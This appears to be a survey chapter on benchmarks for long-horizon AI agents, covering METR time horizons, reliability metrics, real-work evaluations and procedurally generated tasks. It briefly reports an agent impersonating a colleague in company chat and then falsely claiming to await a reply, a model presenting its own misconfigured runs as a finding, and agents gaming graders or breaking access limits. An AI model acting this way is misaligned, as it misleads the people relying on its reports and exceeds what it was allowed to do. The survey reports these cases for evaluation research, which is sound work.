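# Benchmarks for Long-Horizon AI Agency: Planning, Operating Under Change, and Discovering Tools

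## What these benchmarks measure and what they are made of

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems by score. Most early benchmarks for language models were lists of questions, and a program checked the model's answers against a key. In a benchmark for long-horizon agency, the system gets a goal, some tools and a place to use them, and the test records whether it has met the goal after dozens or thousands of steps. The goals range from fixing a software bug to keeping a simulated company solvent for a year.

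### The parts of a test

An *agent* consists of an AI model and the software that runs it. It chooses actions, sees their results and continues towards a goal. The software is called the *harness*, and it gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that sought better agent benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, described the harness as executing the actions the model selects, relaying the outcomes back to it and storing the history. A benchmark score measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), concludes that the harness is often what limits how long a task an agent can finish.

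The *environment* is everything the agent can observe or change during the test: files, applications, simulated people, rules and the clock. An *episode* is one complete run, from start to grading. The *grader* is the program, model or person that decides whether the episode succeeded.

In an invented task, an agent working for a small bicycle shop must order twenty brake pads to arrive by Friday, spend at most 150 dollars, and leave the shop's payment details alone. The environment holds a stock database, two suppliers' catalogues and a simulated clock that starts on Monday. The agent searches the catalogues, finds pads at 6 dollars each and orders twenty. Overnight the first supplier runs out, and the environment cancels the order without sending a message, though the order's status shows the cancellation. An agent that never checks the status will finish by reporting that the pads are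 on their way, when it could have checked on Tuesday and reordered from the other supplier at 7 dollars a pad, 140 dollars in all, for delivery on Thursday.

The grader checks the shop's database instead of that report. At the end of the episode, it looks for a live order of twenty pads, due by Friday, within budget, with the payment details unchanged. Anthropic likewise distinguishes the transcript (everything the agent wrote and did) from the outcome. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the test is whether a reservation exists in the database. Such checks can still give the wrong result. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

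*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task specification as $S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$, where $G$ is the condition that the final state must satisfy, $I$ the conditions that must hold along the way, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of authorised actions and $B$ the budget. In the bicycle shop, $G$ is the live order, $I$ includes leaving the payment details unchanged, $\mathcal{A}$ covers searching and ordering, and $B$ is 150 dollars plus, say, forty tool calls. Task completion requires only that $G$ hold at the end. Policy-compliant completion also requires every action to belong to $\mathcal{A}$ and every condition in $I$ to hold. An agent that gets the pads by switching the shop to a different credit card completes the task but breaks the rules, and the benchmark's designer has to decide how to score that result.

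Changing the number of pads, the deadline, the prices or the supplier that runs out produces a new task from the same template. All the tasks from one template make up a *task family*, and builders often write a program to generate them. An agent's results across a family are better evidence of its ability than its result on a single task, which it may have passed by luck.

### Three meanings of "long"

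A task can be long because it takes many actions. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) has agents play the strategy game Civilization VI through tool calls, and reports that one episode can span over 300 turns and produce thousands of calls. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires, which is different from the number of steps an agent actually takes. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations, so a long transcript may reflect the agent's failures rather than the task's horizon.

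A task can also be long because it would take a skilled person a long time. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, uses this measure for its *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* distinguishes this from the time an agent can run unattended, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand workers could split them up.

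The remaining sense of "long-horizon" is a long period of continuous operation. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated startup for a year of simulated time, which takes hundreds of turns. The year is meant to give early mistakes time to have consequences, as payroll grows and some of the clients are adversarial.

A task can be long by one of these measures and short by another. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), yet Wang and colleagues describe the decisions in it as simple. Debugging that takes an expert an afternoon might need only a few dozen actions. Step counts also aren't comparable across domains. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that agents in physical settings may break down after a small number of actions, while web agents hold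 up at similar counts. Wang and colleagues therefore don't use a single number, and instead call a task long-horizon if success depends on the agent keeping track of earlier results, respecting how one step depends on another, or recovering from setbacks. This definition is vaguer than a count, but it excludes the thousand maths problems and a long quiz, and it includes the brake pads example as a small case.

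*Long-horizon* is sometimes confused with *long-context*, which describes how much text a model can take in at once, and *long-term memory*, which describes whether a system keeps information from one step or session to the next. Chen and colleagues treat both as independent of horizon. A harness can run a long task within a short context by summarising as it goes, though a summary may drop an important fact.

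### Agency as something to measure

Agency has no settled definition. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) reports no widely accepted definition of "AI agent" and instead uses a loose list of criteria: the system can reach a goal without precise instructions, affects the world with little human mediation, and acts as if in pursuit of an objective. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that autonomy and goal-directedness are too thin a basis for defining agency and proposes bringing back richer notions such as belief and intention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates agency, the capacity to act, from autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. An agent that runs calculations unsupervised in the background all day may be highly autonomous but have little power to change anything.

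Benchmark designers need something they can observe, so they mostly define agency more narrowly, as how far an agent that is given a goal brings about the required end state through its own sequence of actions, within the rules and the budget. Agency in this sense doesn't depend on what the agent wants or experiences. It also differs from knowledge. A model could answer any exam question about brake pads and still fail the bicycle-shop task by never looking at the order again. Open Philanthropy complained that most benchmarks of 2023 tested how accurately a chatbot answers self-contained questions, and so gave little idea of how well an agent pursues an open-ended objective.

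In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) argue that agent benchmarks conflate agency with intelligence, because more of either raises the task-completion rate. They propose using the model's internal activations to measure agency by preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, but have not yet validated this approach.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did run an experiment. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use the capabilities one has towards a given goal, and score it as

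$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of capabilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

with each performance an average over runs. One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible two-block tower when every height measurement is noisy. Suppose random choice gives 15 cm on average, the agent's towers average 17 cm, and an agent measuring as well as this one can would average 18 cm. Then GD is 2/3. To find the 18, the researchers test height estimation separately and simulate what an agent with those errors would build. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 and before, were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task and much worse when it was one step in a larger one.

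The method needs tasks that split cleanly into subtasks, and few realistic ones do. There is also a case for counting competence as part of goal-directedness, as the earlier *[Interim research report] Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (2024) does on the ground that an agent unable to carry out a harmful goal poses less danger. Ordinary agent benchmarks in effect measure the two together, so a failure doesn't show whether the agent was unable to do the task or didn't apply itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also raises this confound.

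### Planning, change and tools

Most of this work concerns three abilities: planning over long horizons, operating under change, and discovering tools. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) groups these with coordination between agents in a proposed suite named OWA-Bench.

*Planning* means choosing and ordering actions by their later consequences. In YC-Bench, for example, the agent runs a startup and must decide which contracts to take while the wage bill keeps rising. He et al. tested 12 models in spring 2026, and only three consistently ended with more than the starting capital of $200,000. Over-parallelisation, roughly taking on too much at once, was among the causes of failure.

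*Persistent operation under change* means continuing to work when rules, interfaces or resources shift. Chojecki makes this a requirement called "maintenance closure". Testers alter user interfaces and update software libraries over several days, and the agent must keep a set share of its original score without human patches. The lowest level of Chojecki's scale that includes this requirement sets the share at 80% for seven days. Chojecki illustrates the scale with synthetic experiments, so these figures are part of its design and don't yet show how real agents perform.

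*Tool discovery* means finding a suitable tool, working out what an undocumented one does, or making one, without being told to. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), the agent has to search for tools through a retriever, a search function that returns useful tools mixed with distracting ones. The agent can search forwards from the information it has or backwards from the result it needs. A harder mode blocks some of the useful routes but leaves the task solvable, so the agent has to replan as well as search.

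### One run or many

The same agent can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, since model outputs vary between runs. The simplest score, *pass@1*, is the average success rate on a single attempt. Two other scores use repeated runs: *pass@k* is the share of tasks solved in at least one of *k* runs, and *pass^k* is the share solved in all *k*. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

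$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

If an agent has a *p* = 80% chance of completing a task in each of three independent runs, its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@3) is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 0.8³ = 51.2%.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a shop needs the refund to go through every time. Its estimator is easy to follow by hand. Run a task *n* times, count the *c* successes, and ask what fraction of all possible groups of *k* runs contain only successes:

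$$\text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \quad \text{averaged over tasks.}$$

If a task succeeds in four of five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the task contributes 0.4. Pass@k suits problems where the user can identify a successful attempt and discard the rest, such as writing code that has reliable tests. It makes little sense for ordering the brake pads, because a failed attempt has already sent the wrong order.

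You can't calculate pass^k from an overall success rate, because an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task has a pass^3 of 51.2%, but an agent that always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth has a pass^3 of 80%. Real agents fall in between. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

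In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both pass 29% of tasks on a single run, but GLM-5.2 passes 16% on all eight runs (pass^8) and Kimi K3 passes none. Claude Opus 5.5 drops from 69% to 44%; if every task had the same 69% chance of passing, its pass^8 would be about 5%. Rankings can also change depending on which metric is used. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks twenty times each, GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20. Kimi K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time.

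### Why one success rate on fixed tasks stopped being enough

Repeated runs don't help if the tasks have leaked into training data or become too easy. Once a benchmark is public, its answers can end up in the text that developers train models on. The usual example is SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real issues from software projects. Chen and colleagues cite work finding that a substantial share of its reported solutions reflect leaked training data or weak tests. Fixed tasks also become too easy as agents improve, and a test that nearly every agent passes can no longer separate good agents from better ones. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version, rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year.

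A pass/fail score also doesn't show why a run failed. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A pass/fail grader gives this run a zero, as it would if the agent had found the repository and got the last command wrong. Sometimes the agent isn't at fault. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one public collection, a model provider's content filter crashed the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Because errors can compound over a long run, the step where things visibly go wrong may also be far from the one that needs fixing.

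Researchers take four approaches to these problems. Some rate agents by the amount of skilled human work they can complete, as METR does, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Others generate tasks from rules, so that they can always produce new ones and control what makes them hard. A third group favors running one simulated workplace or business for a long time and checking what state the agent leaves it in. A fourth uses diagnostic benchmarks to test one ability at a time, for example by giving the agent a correct plan and checking whether it can carry it out.

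## The case for measuring agents by the human work they complete

An agent's 80% score on a benchmark means little to anyone who doesn't know how hard the tasks are. METR reports a duration instead. If an agent succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person five hours, a manager or a legislator can form some idea of its ability without reading the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls this the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, though Cotra works at METR.

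Measuring tasks by how long they take humans also keeps results comparable when the tasks change. When agents outgrow an ordinary benchmark, their scores on its successor can't be compared directly with the old ones. Two sets of timed tasks share a scale, so METR can add harder tasks and still compare this year's agents with those of 2019. Some evidence supports this comparison. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals (the ranges of values consistent with the data).

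Time horizons are also relevant to economic and safety questions. Employers pay for work by the hour, so an economist can compare a horizon with a wage or a project plan. People concerned with safety want to know how much work a model could do unsupervised, especially AI research, because a model that does its developer's research could speed up the development of its successors. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. A pass rate on fixed tasks doesn't translate into a judgment about what length of project a model can automate.

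### From human timings to a horizon

METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks as fast as they can, and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If three contractors take 30, 60 and 120 minutes and a fourth gives up, the task counts as 60 minutes long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates.

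Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the original suite of 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, and seven were AI research problems that take eight hours or more. The other 97 came from a collection called HCAST and mostly take between a minute and five hours.

Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task, with a limit on time and tokens. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports around eight runs per task for earlier models.) Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent got the score without doing the work, and METR re-scores those. The whole process involves about a thousand runs and takes at least a week or two.

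The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Let $t$ be the human time for a task and $p$ the agent's chance of success. The curve has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t).$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. Fitting the model gives $\beta$, the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length, and $h$, the time horizon. When $t = h$, the right side is zero, so $p$ is 50%.

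Take an invented agent with these results:

| Human time | Runs that succeed | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 3 |
| 1 hour | 73% | 1 |
| 4 hours | 27% | −1 |
| 16 hours | 5% | −3 |

Task length doubles twice from each row to the next, and the log-odds fall by 2, so $\beta = 1$. The log-odds cross zero midway between one hour and four hours on a logarithmic scale, so the agent's 50% horizon is two hours, although no task in the set takes exactly two hours.

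The same curve gives horizons for other levels of reliability. At 80% success the log-odds are 1.39, so the horizon is 1.39 doublings shorter than two hours, or about 46 minutes. At 99% the log-odds are 4.6, so the horizon is about five minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

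Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against the model's release date, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025, and that exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear or faster-than-exponential growth.

### The November 2026 update

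By early 2026, METR's task suite was nearly too easy to measure the best agents. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that only 19 tasks were estimated to take people longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When an agent rarely fails, there is too little data to show at what task length its success rate drops. In May METR added a notice to its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in June it could not find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 with 38 of its hardest software tasks.

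Kinniment and colleagues therefore added new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, whereas Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes in March 2025. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold if they doubled every seven months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same work.

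Forecasts by people close to the data have changed a lot. In January, Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. After Opus 4.6, Cotra raised it to over 100 hours for the kind of software tasks in METR's suite. The January guess now looks closer, though the 27-hour figure comes from different tasks than the ones Cotra had in mind.

The models did worse when METR gave them work that calls for judgment. In one task they had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than humans. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour figure describes a different kind of work from these judgment tasks.

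Differences in how easily tasks can be used for training may explain the split. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for a recent acceleration in several capability measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A program can check answers in both fields, so they suit reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. A program can also check METR's timed tasks, so the horizon may be growing fastest on the kind of task that developers find easiest to train on.

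Time horizons also vary greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons were growing exponentially in those fields too, but from different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a 27-hour horizon on software tasks does not imply a similar horizon in other fields.

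### What survives the statistical objections

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and recalculates the horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. It uses item-response theory, a method from exam statistics that estimates how hard each question is from who gets it right, and how able each candidate is from which questions they get right. Fithian then fits a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, to convert human time into difficulty for AIs.

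The result is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, a task that takes people ten times as long is barely harder for an AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's graph shows the same distance for each.

The flat stretch may arise because human completion times include work that has little to do with how hard the problem is. METR's researchers watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and saw them spend between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

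Fithian's finding weakens the middle of the graph more than its recent end. Leading agents have long since passed 30 minutes, and human time does track difficulty from there up to the longest tasks in Fithian's data. Fithian leaves open whether this holds for METR's newest and longest tasks, and recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons as task suites grow.

The human timings have drawn harsher criticism. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR had only 286 successful human attempts for its 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, and recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it also offered bonuses for speed. They were also unfamiliar with the work. On issues from METR's own codebase, the engineers who maintain the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors.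 That ratio comes from very few tasks, but if it held generally, work that takes a contractor 27 hours would take someone who knows the project about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

METR accepts the general point. It says its times "likely overestimate" what an expert needs, and it recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. This reading is sensible, but people tend to drop the qualification when they repeat the number.

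Witkin also argues that METR treats each human time as exact, and that accounting for the uncertainty in those times would make the error bars enormous. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, carries that uncertainty through to the horizons and finds that the confidence intervals widen by 14%, much less than Witkin claims. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail.

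Systematic error in the timings is a bigger worry than random error. If METR's contractors were all slow, or all quick, by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 10 hours could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

The doubling time changes much less, by under 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the slope of the line doesn't change. Defenders of the graph usually say this, and Witkin replies that the errors may differ with task length. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks really take an hour, but specialists could do its 16-hour tasks in four. If an agent's measured horizon rose from 1 hour to 16, it would appear to have doubled four times when the true horizon had doubled only twice, so the true doubling time would be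 twice the published one.

ErnestScribbler can't rule out an error of this kind, and describes another that would have the opposite effect. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than reported. Until METR publishes the data that would test this, it's fair to conclude that horizons are growing exponentially and fast, but that any single horizon estimate is accurate to within a factor of two or three at best.

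Witkin also complains that models may have trained on some of the tasks, a problem that better timing wouldn't fix. About a third of the HCAST task families that Witkin could identify in the 2025 suite have solutions on the public internet, and nearly another third are public but have no public solutions.

Time horizons are harder to interpret for very long tasks, because people can often divide the work. Five people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, since each step depends on the last, but a team would break a month-long project into pieces. Cotra suspects that many such projects are really a bunch of shorter tasks "in a trenchcoat". If so, an agent that reliably does 80 hours of work could make headway on projects of almost any size, and a horizon of 1,000 hours would mean little more than one of 100. Cotra doubts that this fully works, since dividing a six-month project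 cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need, which would stop counting work that people can do side by side.

### Whether the hours carry over to real work

In follow-up work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when all of their work is judged, not only the part a program can score. Two projects test this on jobs that somebody needed done.

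The Remote Labor Index gives agents 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, all paid for by clients, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In nearly half of the failures, the work was below a professional standard, and in more than a third, the files were incomplete or malformed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

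In thirteen months, the share of projects that the best agent completed to a professional standard rose from one in forty to two in five. That rise challenges any claim made in 2025 that better benchmark scores would not lead to better performance on real work. A client who gave every project to the best available agent would still get work below professional standard most of the time.

Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the criteria it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on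 work that needed judgment.

A partial score can hide serious errors, as one of the failures shows. When asked to carry out a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do. A supervisor who trusted the write-up would have been worse off than one with no experiment. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

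Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Anyone choosing between them by benchmark scores could miss this 17-point difference.

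No model passed any task, but this result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Epoch had earlier dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once a model can do them, it will always consist of tasks that models can't do. The scores on the remaining tasks and the rate at which tasks are removed are more informative.

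Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader comparison, using figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. Naam uses an extrapolation of METR's trend to 1 September, which gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Much of this gap comes from extrapolation. The 26.7-hour horizon at 80% comes from Epoch's capability index rather than a METR measurement. METR's own November figure was 27 hours at 50%, which implies a considerably shorter horizon at 80%. When Naam matches the figures by model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The internal figures may also include requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. Still, a factor of 30 is too large for definitions alone to explain, and it is consistent with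 Epoch's results. Agents complete far longer tasks when someone has written out the goal and built a checker than when they work from an ordinary request at an ordinary company.

### What human time leaves out

Kwa and colleagues list several ways their tasks differ from real ones, and the list overlaps heavily with what other benchmark designers want to measure. Files and services seldom change significantly unless the agent changes them, and no other agents take part. Few tasks involve a scarce resource, and in few does a single mistake carry a penalty. The researchers also scored tasks of a minute or longer for "messiness", using 16 such factors. None of the models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

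In the bicycle-shop task, the supplier runs out of stock overnight and nobody tells the agent. In a METR-style version, the supplier's stock wouldn't change, so an agent that never rechecks an order would get full marks. Two agents could both have a 27-hour horizon even if only one of them notices when something has gone wrong. METR-style tasks also leave out long continuous operation, such as a simulated workday, for the same reason.

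Another gap is tool discovery. METR's harness supplies the agent with tools, and METR chooses and adjusts the harness on a practice set so that the agent doesn't fail for spurious reasons. This is right for measuring what a model can do at its best, but it removes the work of finding a suitable tool or learning what an undocumented one does, and a person starting a new job spends a good deal of time on both.

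A time horizon accounts for rule-breaking only through the check for cheating, which is part of the wider problem of grader errors. An agent that finishes a task after reading files it wasn't allowed to open gets the same credit as one that followed its instructions, unless the task's own scoring covers such violations. This omission matters for safety research because an agent that can do 27 hours of human work is more worrying if it ignores limits.

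In principle, METR could pay people to do tasks in which a supplier fails, a tool lacks instructions or a shortcut is off limits, but timing them would be expensive. Timing each of fifty 32-hour tasks twice would take 3,200 hours and cost between $160,000 and $320,000 at the hourly rates METR paid for HCAST, before any bonuses or failed attempts. Each variation that alters a task's difficulty would need new timings, and testing how an agent copes with change requires many variations.

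## The case for generating tasks from rules

With a computer program, producing a hundred variations of a task takes about as much work as producing one. *Procedural generation* means using a program to make tasks or environments from a set of parameters and a random *seed*, a number that determines every random choice the program makes.

Newly generated tasks are hard to memorise. Solutions to some of METR's tasks are on the public internet, but a task that a program has just written has no solution online. A program can also write many tasks, which reduces the statistical error. If an agent succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points on 97 independent tasks and 1.6 points on 1,000.

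A designer who writes the rules can also set the difficulty in advance. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, telecom tasks take 59.6 steps on average and airline tasks take 24.9. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) compares three models that scored 74–79% on τ²-bench's retail tasks and 34–49% on its telecom tasks. An average score on such a benchmark depends on how many tasks of each kind the builders wrote, and it can't separate the effect of task length from the effect of subject matter.

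The program that generates a task can usually compute the right answer as well, so grading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Anyone with the generator and the seed can recreate the exact task months later, to check a disputed result or to see whether a failed run would have succeeded with a different harness.

### From game levels to language-model agents

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers also had a problem with memorisation. For years they compared agents mainly on Atari games, where an agent could do well by learning the quirks of a few fixed levels. Procgen, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, has 16 games with generated levels and tests agents on levels they haven't trained on. In some of the games, agents needed about 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The NetHack Learning Environment (2020) uses an old game that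 generates a new dungeon for every episode and hides most of the map.

DeepMind's XLand (2021) generated the goals as well as the worlds. Avalon (2022) put agents in generated 3D wildernesses where they had to find food and avoid predators. Its 20 tasks share the same physics, actions and reward, and differ only in what the world contains. For example, the food might be up a cliff in one world and behind a door in another. Researchers could build worlds with both obstacles to see whether an agent combined skills it had learned separately.

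All of those agents learned by playing. Language models already have broad knowledge and can attempt a game from a written prompt. BALROG (2024) converted six existing games, including NetHack, into text and images for them. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) objects that BALROG added no tasks aimed at particular abilities. More recent generators produce tasks designed for language-model agents.

### How a generator works

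A generator starts from a *template*. For the bicycle shop, the template might be to order some number of a part by some day, within some budget, from two suppliers, one of which will fail. The *parameters* fill in the blanks, each within a permitted range, such as 5 to 40 parts or 4 to 12 dollars per part. Seed 7 might produce an order for twenty brake pads, a Friday deadline, prices of 6 and 7 dollars, a budget of 150 dollars and a supplier failure on Monday night. The same seed in the same version of the program always gives the same task.

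The program also computes a solution, either by running a solver on the finished task or by choosing the solution first and deriving the rules from it. Here the solver finds that twenty pads from the second supplier cost 140 dollars, which is within the budget, so the task is solvable. If the second supplier had charged 8 dollars per pad, the order would have cost 160 dollars and no agent could have passed. The program would have discarded that task and generated another.

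An agent can pass some solvable tasks without the skills they are meant to test. For example, if the more expensive supplier is the one that fails, an agent can pass by ordering the cheapest pads and never checking the order. The program can run a deliberately simple agent on every task and reject the ones that agent solves. It can also compare each new task with those it has already accepted, since two seeds may produce nearly identical tasks.

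The last step is to separate the training seeds from the evaluation seeds. Agentick has 2,000 training seeds and 25 evaluation seeds for every combination of task and difficulty. It publishes the rule that produces the evaluation seeds, so every entrant faces the same episodes and anyone can reproduce a result, but anyone can also train on those episodes. Publishing the seeds helps honest developers avoid training on them by accident. A benchmark that has to withstand deliberate training needs to keep its test seeds secret or draw them after the agents have been submitted.

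### AgentCE-Bench's two controls

AgentCE-Bench, which Yang and colleagues first called ACE-Bench, builds every task from one kind of puzzle. The agent gets a grid with five rows and seven columns, such as a week's timetable of university courses. Some slots are already filled, and the agent must fill the *H* hidden ones, choosing from 25 candidates for each.

The generator first fills the whole grid, which becomes the solution, and then derives *global constraints* that the solution satisfies, such as a cap on the total price. Next it empties H slots and gives each one local rules, typically about two attributes. Some wrong candidates break these local rules, and an agent can eliminate them one at a time. The others, called *decoys*, satisfy the local rules but make the grid as a whole break a global constraint. The *decoy budget B* is the total number of decoys across the grid.

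Suppose three slots are empty, the true courses cost 300, 200 and 250, and the three together may cost at most 750. The course in the first slot may also cost at most 400. A course at 450 breaks that rule and is easy to eliminate. A course at 380 obeys it but brings the total to 830, so it can serve as a decoy. When the agent places it, the running total is only 380, and the total doesn't exceed the limit until the agent fills the other slots. The generator first looks for decoys like this, which stay plausible while later slots are empty, and relaxes that criterion if it can't find one after 30 attempts.

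The generator must also avoid accidentally creating a second valid answer. A course costing 100 in the second slot would bring the total back down to 730, even with the first decoy in place, so the generator would reject it. It accepts a decoy only if the decoy breaks a global constraint for every combination of true courses and decoys in the earlier decoy slots, with true courses in all the later ones.

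That condition guarantees a unique solution. In any filled grid that obeys the local rules and contains at least one decoy, every slot after the last decoy in the generator's order holds the true course. The generator has already checked that this decoy fails regardless of what the earlier slots hold, so only the true grid remains.

The agent has to ask questions, such as which candidates cost at most 460, because it can't read all the candidates' attributes directly. A checker reports only whether the global constraints hold, not which one the agent has broken. All the answers come from stored files, so the environment adds almost no delay. Yang and colleagues found that interaction with the environment takes up 34% of evaluation time on WebArena, which simulates websites, and 41% on τ²-bench, where a language model plays the customer.

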